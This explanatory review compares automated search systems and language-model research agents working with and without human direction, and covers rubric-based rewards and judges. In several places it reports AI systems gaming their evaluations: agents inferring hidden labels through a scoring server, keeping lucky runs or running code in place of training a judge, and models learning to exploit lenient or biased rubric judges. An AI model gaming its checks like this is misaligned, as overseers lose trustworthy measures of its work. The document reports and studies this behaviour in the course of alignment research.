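AgentDiscover lets its coding agent choose the search procedure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues see fixing the procedure in advance as a bet that the designer will understand the problem better than the language model, and they cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* and the no-free-lunch theorem as reasons not to do so. The agent can query its database for the best candidate for each idea, which reproduces the selection rule of MAP-Elites. It can also follow the rule of Monte Carlo tree search, combine the two, or do something else.

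When the agent gets stuck, or its context becomes too expensive to reread, it records what it has learned and stops. A fresh agent then continues with the same database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect the new agent to find new ideas more easily because it is not committed to its predecessor's reasoning. An optional second agent studies the logs of past sessions and writes advice for later ones, so the system can produce some of its own seeds.

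On a programming task published by Anthropic, AgentDiscover produced a program that ran in 960 processor cycles, the fewest of any system in the comparison. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 with the same budget, and AgentDiscover reached comparable cycle counts while spending less on the model. Its programs would also have placed first in seven past programming contests with human competitors.

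These results suggest that a capable model can work without a fixed search procedure. They don't isolate the effect of removing it, because AgentDiscover also adds a structured memory, fresh sessions and the freedom to write its own tools. People still have to supply a sound evaluator. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct several evaluators from earlier work because they could give high scores to programs that exploited loopholes.

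### When each test is a laboratory experiment

How much time expert advice saves depends on how long each trial takes. In one of the πBO experiments, a search guided by a good expert belief found a better result in 4 trials than an ordinary search did in 50. Running 46 fewer trials saves less than a minute if each takes a second, but more than six weeks if each takes a day.

Materials research is closer to the second case, because a person or robot has to make and test each sample. UChicago News' *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* describes a system that the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory developed for Polybot, a robotic laboratory. The software monitors results as they arrive. If progress declines, it prompts the researchers to decide whether to change the strategy or refine the range of designs under consideration.

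The team used Polybot to develop a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. Its performance was two and a half times that of polymers made with the previous leading technique. But UChicago News doesn't report any run of Polybot without human intervention, so we can't tell how much the researchers' decisions contributed.

Asking for help only when progress slows saves both experts' time and laboratory time. But a search can keep improving a mediocre type of design without ever triggering a request. An expert who looked at the results earlier might have suggested a better type.

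### Which studies measured time?

Georgiev and colleagues measured how computing power affects the time to a result, but they did not run a similar experiment on hints. On the first autocorrelation inequality, they ran AlphaEvolve 100 times with 2 parallel threads and 10 times with 20. The runs with 20 threads passed the published bound much sooner but used more computing power in total. Their closest experiment on hints, on the Erdős problem, compared results after equal time.

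Gideoni and colleagues measured the hours and money that different search methods used, and estimated how likely each simple method was to match ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. For the expert prompt, however, they reported only how many runs reached the target. Farahbakhsh and colleagues measured scores against spending on the model, and Lin and colleagues measured how quickly the finished controllers learned. UChicago News describes the Polybot workflow as much more efficient but gives no times.

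Any figure for how much expert advice speeds up these searches is therefore an inference. The circle-packing runs described earlier allow a rough estimate. ShinkaEvolve reached the target in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of three without it. If those were the true success rates, the expert prompt would cut the average number of runs needed from three to one for a user who restarted after each failure. But six runs are too few to rely on. Even if the prompt made no difference, four successes distributed at random among the six runs would include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five.

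## Do automated AI researchers do better when people set their direction?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two more comparisons of searches with and without human direction, on a much larger scale than the circle-packing runs. They used automated researchers, language-model agents that propose, run and analyse their own experiments. The agents worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In the first study, a team of agents did much better when each agent got its own vague direction. In the second, detailed ideas from experienced researchers made no measurable difference.

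### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision simulates that situation with two language models. A small, weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Some labels are wrong, so the strong model does best if it learns what the weak model mostly gets right without copying its mistakes.

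The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which EleutherAI, an AI research group, defines as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75. A student that copied the weak model, mistakes included, would get a PGR of 0.

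*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that searched for training methods with a high PGR. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and started with code for several earlier methods. It could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code with the other agents, and send predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

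Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

However, the agents had some large advantages. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose among methods. Searching with unlimited access to test scores tends to produce methods that suit those particular questions, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works.

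Some of the successful methods would have been hard to pick in advance. One that reached 0.93 looked inside the strong model for a signal that separates true answers from false ones, and gave more weight to examples where that signal agreed with the weak label. It then adjusted the student to give the same verdict when the two chatbot answers swapped places. Wen and colleagues say that many directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents. If they had assigned only the directions they expected to work, they might have missed these methods.

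### A different starting point for each agent

The team that reached 0.97 had some human direction. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, the researchers recommended a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent. One was interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents got no directions.

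The team given directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The team without directions still reached almost three times the human result, which puts its PGR a little below 0.69.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to idea collapse, which repeated selection also causes in evolutionary search. To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods and calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents at each point in the run:

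H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work on nine different families of ideas, every share is 1/9 and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six work in one family and three in another, H is 0.92 bits. If all nine work in the same family, H is 0. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally popular families, which is nine for 3.17 bits and about 1.9 for 0.92 bits.

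The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed diverse. Its early lead in entropy follows from the design, since its agents started in different places. That the lead lasted is more informative, because the agents could read one another's results and copy the best one.

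This is still weak evidence that diversity itself raised the score. The directions also gave the agents the researchers' judgment that interpretability and reweighting were worth trying. Giving all nine agents the full list of directions would have provided the same information without pushing them to spread out, but Wen and colleagues don't report such a test. They also ran only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team aren't independent trials, because they share findings and one agent's lucky discovery can raise the whole team's score.

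### Guidance that got in the way

Wen and colleagues also tried stronger kinds of guidance during development, and these made the agents perform worse. They say this was consistent across many runs, but they did not confirm it at full scale.

One kind was a fixed workflow, in which agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and then analyse the results. Agents with no prescribed workflow did better. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, they first ran a small experiment to check the assumption, while agents on the fixed workflow went ahead with planning and full training anyway.

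The researchers also tried giving the agents specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. The agents made much less progress than with vague directions. Many of the ideas clustered around a few approaches, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only reduced the clustering. Other ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted computing time on them when they would otherwise have changed course after the first bad results. Because these ideas came from a language model, the test is weak evidence about specific ideas from human experts.

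Wen and colleagues make a similar argument against evolutionary search. If a promising method fails because one setting made its training unstable, a search that goes by scores alone may abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again.

In this study, then, the agents benefited from hints about where to look but not from instructions about how to work.

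### How much of the gain was real?

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of training a model to judge it. Others kept the results of lucky runs or used the scoring server to work out hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic reports that the researchers caught and disqualified the entries. Because the mathematics and coding tasks were easy to game, the researchers used only the chat task for the search and kept the other two for testing transfer.

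For that test, Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and allowed changes only to their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the strong model's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. On the production data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences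 too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it, well below the best.

None of these tests compares the directed team's methods with the undirected team's, so we don't know whether human directions led to methods that transfer better or only to methods that score better on the chat task.

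### Ten alignment failures in small models

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested human direction with more runs and more detailed ideas in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, trained models with two to seven billion parameters. Each run aimed to reduce one of ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

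A run begins with a literature review. Four agents search the web and write a shared survey, with a summary of each published method and instructions for reproducing it. Five automated researchers then work in parallel, in rounds, for up to 48 hours.

1. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of the team's earlier results, searches the web, and picks a method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
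3. A separate monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or training data from a more capable model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. An evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to the shared forum.

Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. On each one, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

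score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

A method can't win by doing very well on two benchmarks if its fraction on the third is 0. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give a score of 0, although their ordinary average is 0.6. Raising the last fraction to 0.1 raises the score to 0.43. The evaluator also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The figure was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

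### How long did it take to beat the researchers?

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

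The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Teams took 6.4 hours on average to beat that idea, from almost no time on reward hacking to 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, teams took 8.6 hours on average.

These figures count time from the team's first idea, so they leave out the literature review. They also measure the team's elapsed time, so five agents would do about 32 hours of work in those 6.4 hours. At the study's estimate of $4 per agent-hour, the language model would cost about $130, less than the $150 the researchers earned per hour. That estimate excludes the cost of GPUs.

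Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. In its summary, however, Anthropic also says the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

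### Thirty runs with a researcher's idea and thirty without

Chen and colleagues tested human ideas as seeds by starting 30 new runs, each from one of the researchers' ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully before building on it. They could bring in other ideas at any time, and could switch to a different mechanism if it clearly did better after the original had been given a fair try. In another 30 runs, on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own direction.

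The two groups performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But they say that the experiment "does not test whether human ideas help", because both groups read the same literature. Even the agents without a researcher's idea had a survey of other researchers' published ideas. The comparison therefore tests only whether it matters who picks the starting point.

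The human ideas may also have been too similar to what the agents would have tried anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same honest answers under pressure that it gave without pressure, using the model's own answers as targets. Both also drew on some of the same earlier papers. They differed mainly in their choice of training prompts. The human idea concentrated on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' method used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

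The number of runs ranged from one of each kind on power seeking to seven on jailbreaks, so a benefit on a particular failure could easily go unnoticed.

### Five different ideas for five agents

In the main comparison, all five agents in a team started from the same human idea, so it couldn't show whether giving them different ideas would help. Chen and colleagues tested this separately on jailbreaks. They ran three kinds of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams with one idea shared by all five agents, and teams with a different idea for each agent.

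The teams with no human idea finished highest on average, but the differences were within the margin of error. The three curves stayed that close throughout the run, so there is also no sign that human ideas saved time early on.

The different ideas made the search more diverse, but only briefly. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of the families over a moving window of eleven methods. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. These values aren't directly comparable with those of Wen and colleagues, who measured entropy across agents at one moment and used different families.

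The agents also converged on similar methods for other failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they scored. Across the ten runs, the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run, while diversity stayed near half its maximum and fell slightly.

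### Forcing the agents to be original

Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent convergence directly. In two extra runs, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web for work similar to each proposed method, then scored the method out of 100 for surprise. An agent could train only methods that scored above 60, but it could try again any number of times after a rejection.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
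| Surprise rating of the human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise rating of the best method, without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise rating of the best method, with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Share of the gap closed, without the filter | 23% | 41% |
| Share of the gap closed, with the filter | 34% | 41% |

The filter worked as a check on originality and did not lower the scores. The results were different in Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. The original method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the original method for sycophancy was worse, and barely better than no training. The researchers ran each condition only once, so even the gain from 23% to 34% could be chance.

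The table also shows that the judge found the human ideas no more surprising than the agents' own. These researchers' proposals may have been the wrong seeds for moving a search away from its usual ideas.

### Which parts of the setup mattered?

On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues reran the search without some of its parts and compared the best scores over the first 150 methods.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
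|---|---|
| Forum, literature survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and internet, but no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and literature survey, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

Without internet access, the survey raised the result by almost nine percentage points. That suggests published knowledge is a useful seed, even for agents that don't benefit from an extra idea from a researcher. But each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than the gaps between these rows. The survey also did better without the internet than with it, which is hard to explain except as chance.

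Limits on the training method had a larger effect. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, closed 4.5% of the gap when they could construct any data they wanted and 6.0% when they could use only public data. With a free choice of method, they closed 26.4%. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%. An expert who insisted on the simplest standard method would therefore have prevented most of the gains. These are also single runs, but the differences are much larger than in the other experiments.

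### Did the methods work on other tests and models?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every failure, in Petri's conversations. These tests are stronger than those of Wen and colleagues, whose agents could check their test scores without limit.

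Transfer depended on searching with several benchmarks at once. When a team optimised for a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. But it closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so a single transfer test could have made the method seem to transfer better or worse than it did.

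A higher score didn't always mean better behaviour in Petri, either. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner. If that pattern holds generally, a seed that raises the best score by a few points may not make the model safer.

The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

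In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, they had closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The method from the first study had failed to transfer from small models to a production model. This experiment doesn't show that such a transfer would work, because the agents searched directly on the production model. The released model also went through much broader training, while the agents optimised for the same kind of audit that measured their success.

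### Why did directions help in only one study?

The studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can account for the results with certainty.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Alignment-failure study |
|---|---|---|
| Human direction | A vague area for each agent | A detailed proposal, shared or one per agent |
| Agents | Nine, using Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Knowledge available to all agents | Code for several earlier methods | A literature survey and web search |
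| Problem | Published methods recovered at most 0.23 of the gap | Widely studied, with several published remedies |
| Comparison | One team of each kind | 30 runs of each kind, plus seven of each kind on jailbreaks |
| Effect of direction | Faster progress and a higher final score | No measurable effect |

Chance probably doesn't fully explain the gap between a little under 0.69 and 0.97, because the gap is large and the change in diversity fits the researchers' explanation. But chance is the simplest explanation, and Wen and colleagues compared only one team with one other. Scores in the later study also varied a lot between repeated runs.

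Vague directions may also work better than specific ones. An agent can keep finding new ideas in an area such as interpretability for days, but it can test and reject a detailed proposal within a few rounds. That would explain why five different proposals made the search more diverse for only about 20 methods. The poor results with ready-made ideas in the first study also suggest this, but those ideas came from Claude and were already clustered, so their lack of variety may have been the cause. Neither study compared vague and specific directions from the same experts.

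Claude Opus 4.8, the newer model, might need less help. AutoDiscovery gained less from its elaborate search method when it used a newer language model. But the jailbreak teams using Opus 4.8 still showed idea collapse, ending up with little more than one family of methods. If the model made directions unnecessary, it must have settled on a good family. Chen and colleagues did not run an older model for comparison.

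The texts better support the literature survey as an explanation. Every agent could read in it which methods existed and how to reproduce them, so a researcher's idea added less. The overlap between the human and automated methods for deception fits this explanation, as does the gain from the survey when the agents had no internet. The survey may also have contributed to the convergence, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dominant literature on each failure.

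A survey can replace expert direction only if the literature already contains a good answer, so it is hard to separate the survey's effect from how well studied the problem is. For jailbreaks and deception, published techniques gave the agents a good starting point, and settling on one of them did little harm. In weak-to-strong supervision, the published methods did poorly, and a team that settled on a familiar approach such as self-training missed better ones. Sycophancy fits this pattern less well, because it is widely studied, but almost all the agents used one technique and they closed only 26% of the gap. That left plenty of room for a better direction, but the researchers' ideas didn't supply one.

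The survey and the well-studied problems together seem the most likely reason that human ideas made no difference in the second study. How specific the directions are may also matter, but this is untested.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The jailbreak problem would be a good place to start, since Chen and colleagues already have seven runs of each kind there. The new experiment would compare teams with no direction, teams whose agents each get a different vague area, and teams whose agents each get a different detailed proposal. The same experts should write both the areas and the proposals. Half the teams of each kind would have the survey and the internet, and the other half would have neither. Seven runs for each of the six combinations would take 42 teams. At $4 per agent-hour, running every team for 48 hours would cost about $40,000 in total, plus the GPUs.

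If vague areas helped with or without the survey, and detailed proposals helped in neither case, the form of the direction would be the likely cause. If both kinds of direction helped only without the survey, published knowledge would have been substituting for the experts' direction. If neither helped, the explanation would have to be the problem, the model or chance.

Researchers could separate those three by returning to weak-to-strong supervision and running several teams with and without vague directions, using both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. If directions helped both models, that would point to the problem as the explanation. If they helped only Opus 4.6, that would point to the model, and if they helped neither, the original result was probably luck. Researchers should also give every agent in some teams the full list of directions, to show whether agents gain from the ideas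 on the list or from dividing them up. At the original price of $18,000 per team, seven runs of each of the four basic conditions in this second stage would cost about $500,000.

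## What do expert rubrics and lists of known failures add and miss?

In the experiments on automated researchers, the experts' knowledge went mostly into the ideas that the agents tried first. Experts can also put their knowledge into the evaluator, as a rubric that describes good work or a list of known failures. The evaluator can then score work that no simple measurement covers. But a search gets better at whatever its evaluator rewards, so it will also exploit the evaluator's mistakes and neglect whatever the experts left out.

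### From a rubric to a reward

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to open questions in medicine and science.

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The criteria include using the right formula, recommending a safe first dose and explaining why doctors don't give the full calculated amount at once.
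2. The same model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The weights of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight, give its reward.
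6. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Step 5 as a formula is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses another essential one gets 1.7/2.7, or 0.63.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. Training on these ratings raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on ratings made without a rubric. The GPQA-Diamond gain is in some ways better evidence, because HealthBench answers are also scored against a rubric.

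In a separate experiment on HealthBench, they compared several sources for the reward.

| Training method | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

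Gunjal and colleagues call the last two results comparable. Expert knowledge helped, but a model could get enough of it from a good answer to write the criteria. In their main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

### Rubrics taken from research papers

A research plan is harder to check than a medical answer, because the real test is to carry it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used published papers as their source of expertise. For each paper, one language model wrote a research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan, and another selected the ten best criteria. The model being trained was given only the goal. A frozen copy of that model was also given the criteria and graded the plans, on the theory that checking a plan against a list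 is easier than writing the plan.

For each criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which the researchers drew partly from known failures of AI-written research ideas, such as vagueness and overlooked flaws. The criterion counted only if that part broke none of the guidelines. The reward was the share of criteria that counted, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

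To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and scored them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plans. They also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. However, they more often found the original model's plans clearer and more feasible, and nobody carried out the plans.

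The skill also carried over to other fields. A model trained only on medical papers scored 15% higher than the original on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects, where it also beat the model trained on such preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learn what is generally desirable in a research plan. But a panel of three language models graded these plans instead of experts, and in the machine-learning study such a panel had agreed only modestly with the human experts.

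### How a rubric can favour accepted methods

Criteria taken from a paper can describe the paper's solution as well as its problem. One of Goel and colleagues' research goals is to develop a method that improves the instructions telling language models how to use software tools, by learning from the models' experience with those tools. The rubric also requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that solved the problem in another way would lose credit for that criterion.

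Suppose a team is searching for ways to make a language model admit when it is unsure. Suppose also that a standard method reduces overconfident answers by 20%, a new mechanism reduces them by 30%, and the team's experts have written four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Standard method | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a clear hypothesis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses an established training technique | 3 | 3 | 0 |
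| Compares the result with a baseline | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains the result by a recognised mechanism | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Each criterion is reasonable, and methods that meet all four probably work more often than methods that don't. But the new mechanism, which is the better method, gets half the standard method's score. If a proposer in training suggests the standard method seven times and the new mechanism once, the average score is about 9.4. The new mechanism scores well below that, so training makes it less likely to appear again.

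An evolutionary search has the same problem even if it keeps the new mechanism for a while. A variant that replaces the unfamiliar technique with an established one scores 8, even if its measured result gets worse. Replacing the new mechanism with a recognised one as well raises the score to 10. Because each step raises the score, the search returns to the standard method.

### Rewarding outcomes

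The simplest reply is to reward the measured result. In the example, the team could add a criterion for beating the best previous result, which only the new mechanism meets. This criterion would have to be worth more than 5 points to change the ranking. At 6 points, the new mechanism would win by 11 to 10. If the team also dropped the two criteria about accepted methods, the candidates would tie at 5 points on the remaining criteria, and any weight on the new criterion would put the new mechanism ahead.

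Some evidence supports combining measurements with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes an experiment in which checkable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either did alone. But the experiment used each reward on a different kind of question, so it didn't test what happens when the two disagree about the same candidate.

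The larger difficulty is that people tend to use rubrics when they can't easily measure the outcome. Goel and colleagues chose them because research plans are slow and expensive to carry out, and in medicine often impossible to simulate.

### Revising the criteria during the search

Another response is to change the criteria as the search produces results. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) tested this using scoring formulas rather than a written rubric. The search was for programs that solve 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables.

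Testing a program on large problems takes a lot of compute, so an expert formula predicted its performance on them from its results on smaller ones. One version of the search kept this formula fixed. In the other, a language model kept writing new formulas, and the harness ranked every program under each formula and averaged the rankings, giving more weight to newer formulas and to those that agreed with the rest. Another agent reviewed the formulas and adjusted their weights.

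One run with the fixed expert formula solved problems of up to 2,560 variables and found the fastest program in the study, but a second run reached only 640. A comparable run with revised formulas reached 1,280. Three runs are too few to establish which approach is better on average, but they show that a good expert criterion can be hard to beat.

The expert formula can also overrate a program that has been tested only on small problems. In an earlier search, it would have ranked one program second among 414 because the program's results fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. The combined ranking put that program 172nd.

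Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra acknowledge that giving more weight to formulas that agree strengthens any bias most of the formulas share. In the invented example, a new criterion that favoured the unfamiliar mechanism would disagree with several that favoured accepted methods, so it might get no weight. Revising a rubric therefore doesn't necessarily make a search more open to new ideas.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

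Even a good rubric needs a judge to apply it, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models then checked the judges' decisions.

At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

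Most of the mistakes were simple. The weak judge gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion, counted points that the answer never stated, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

One judge may just be stricter than another, so a gap between their scores doesn't prove that a model is exploiting the more lenient one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes looking for a gap that grows during training, which a constant difference in strictness can't produce. Goel and colleagues saw such a gap after about step 120, when their grader's scores kept rising but a stronger model's did not. They used the version of their trained model from step 100.

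Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem easier to study by planting known biases in a judge. The reward became

biased score = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if an answer has a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to produce the feature while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Training with an unbiased judge raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1, so the model ended up worse than before training.

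The model exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation of that bias began around step 478. If the same applies to research, a criterion such as "uses an established technique" could be especially easy to exploit, because good work often uses one.

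### What a rubric leaves out

A better judge can't correct for what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model before and after training with the stronger judge on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and about 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

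The experts who preferred Goel and colleagues' trained model also judged the work as a whole, so training on a rubric doesn't always make the work worse. The 750-word limit may have helped, because it stopped the model from earning credit by adding more and more material. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their panel may have biases of its own.

Adding known failures to rubrics has had mixed results. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a language model can't easily predict which errors another model will make, and that doing so takes human experience. Goel and colleagues' seven guidelines, which drew on failures people had already observed, seemed to help much more. A smaller model trained without them satisfied 19.8% of the criteria, compared with 29.7% when trained with them. But the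 test applied the same guidelines, which favored the model trained with them.

### Starting from a known failure

Experts can also use a known failure to test a model directly. In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as an office assistant discovering its own mistake in a financial report. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the documents and tools that the scenario requires. Over many turns, it responds to what the tested model does, for example by pressuring it to hide the mistake. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception. Humans supply the scenario and the list of behaviours to score, and the auditor works out the details.

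*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also repairs the failure. Its agent needs only one example of the unwanted behaviour, which may come from an audit.

1. The agent describes the failure and guesses why the user's message caused it.
2. It varies the guess, making at most two changes at a time, to predict what other messages would cause the same failure.
3. For each variation, it generates 20 harmful messages and 20 harmless ones that look similar. The results guide the next round of variations.
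4. It sets aside some of the most different variations as a test.
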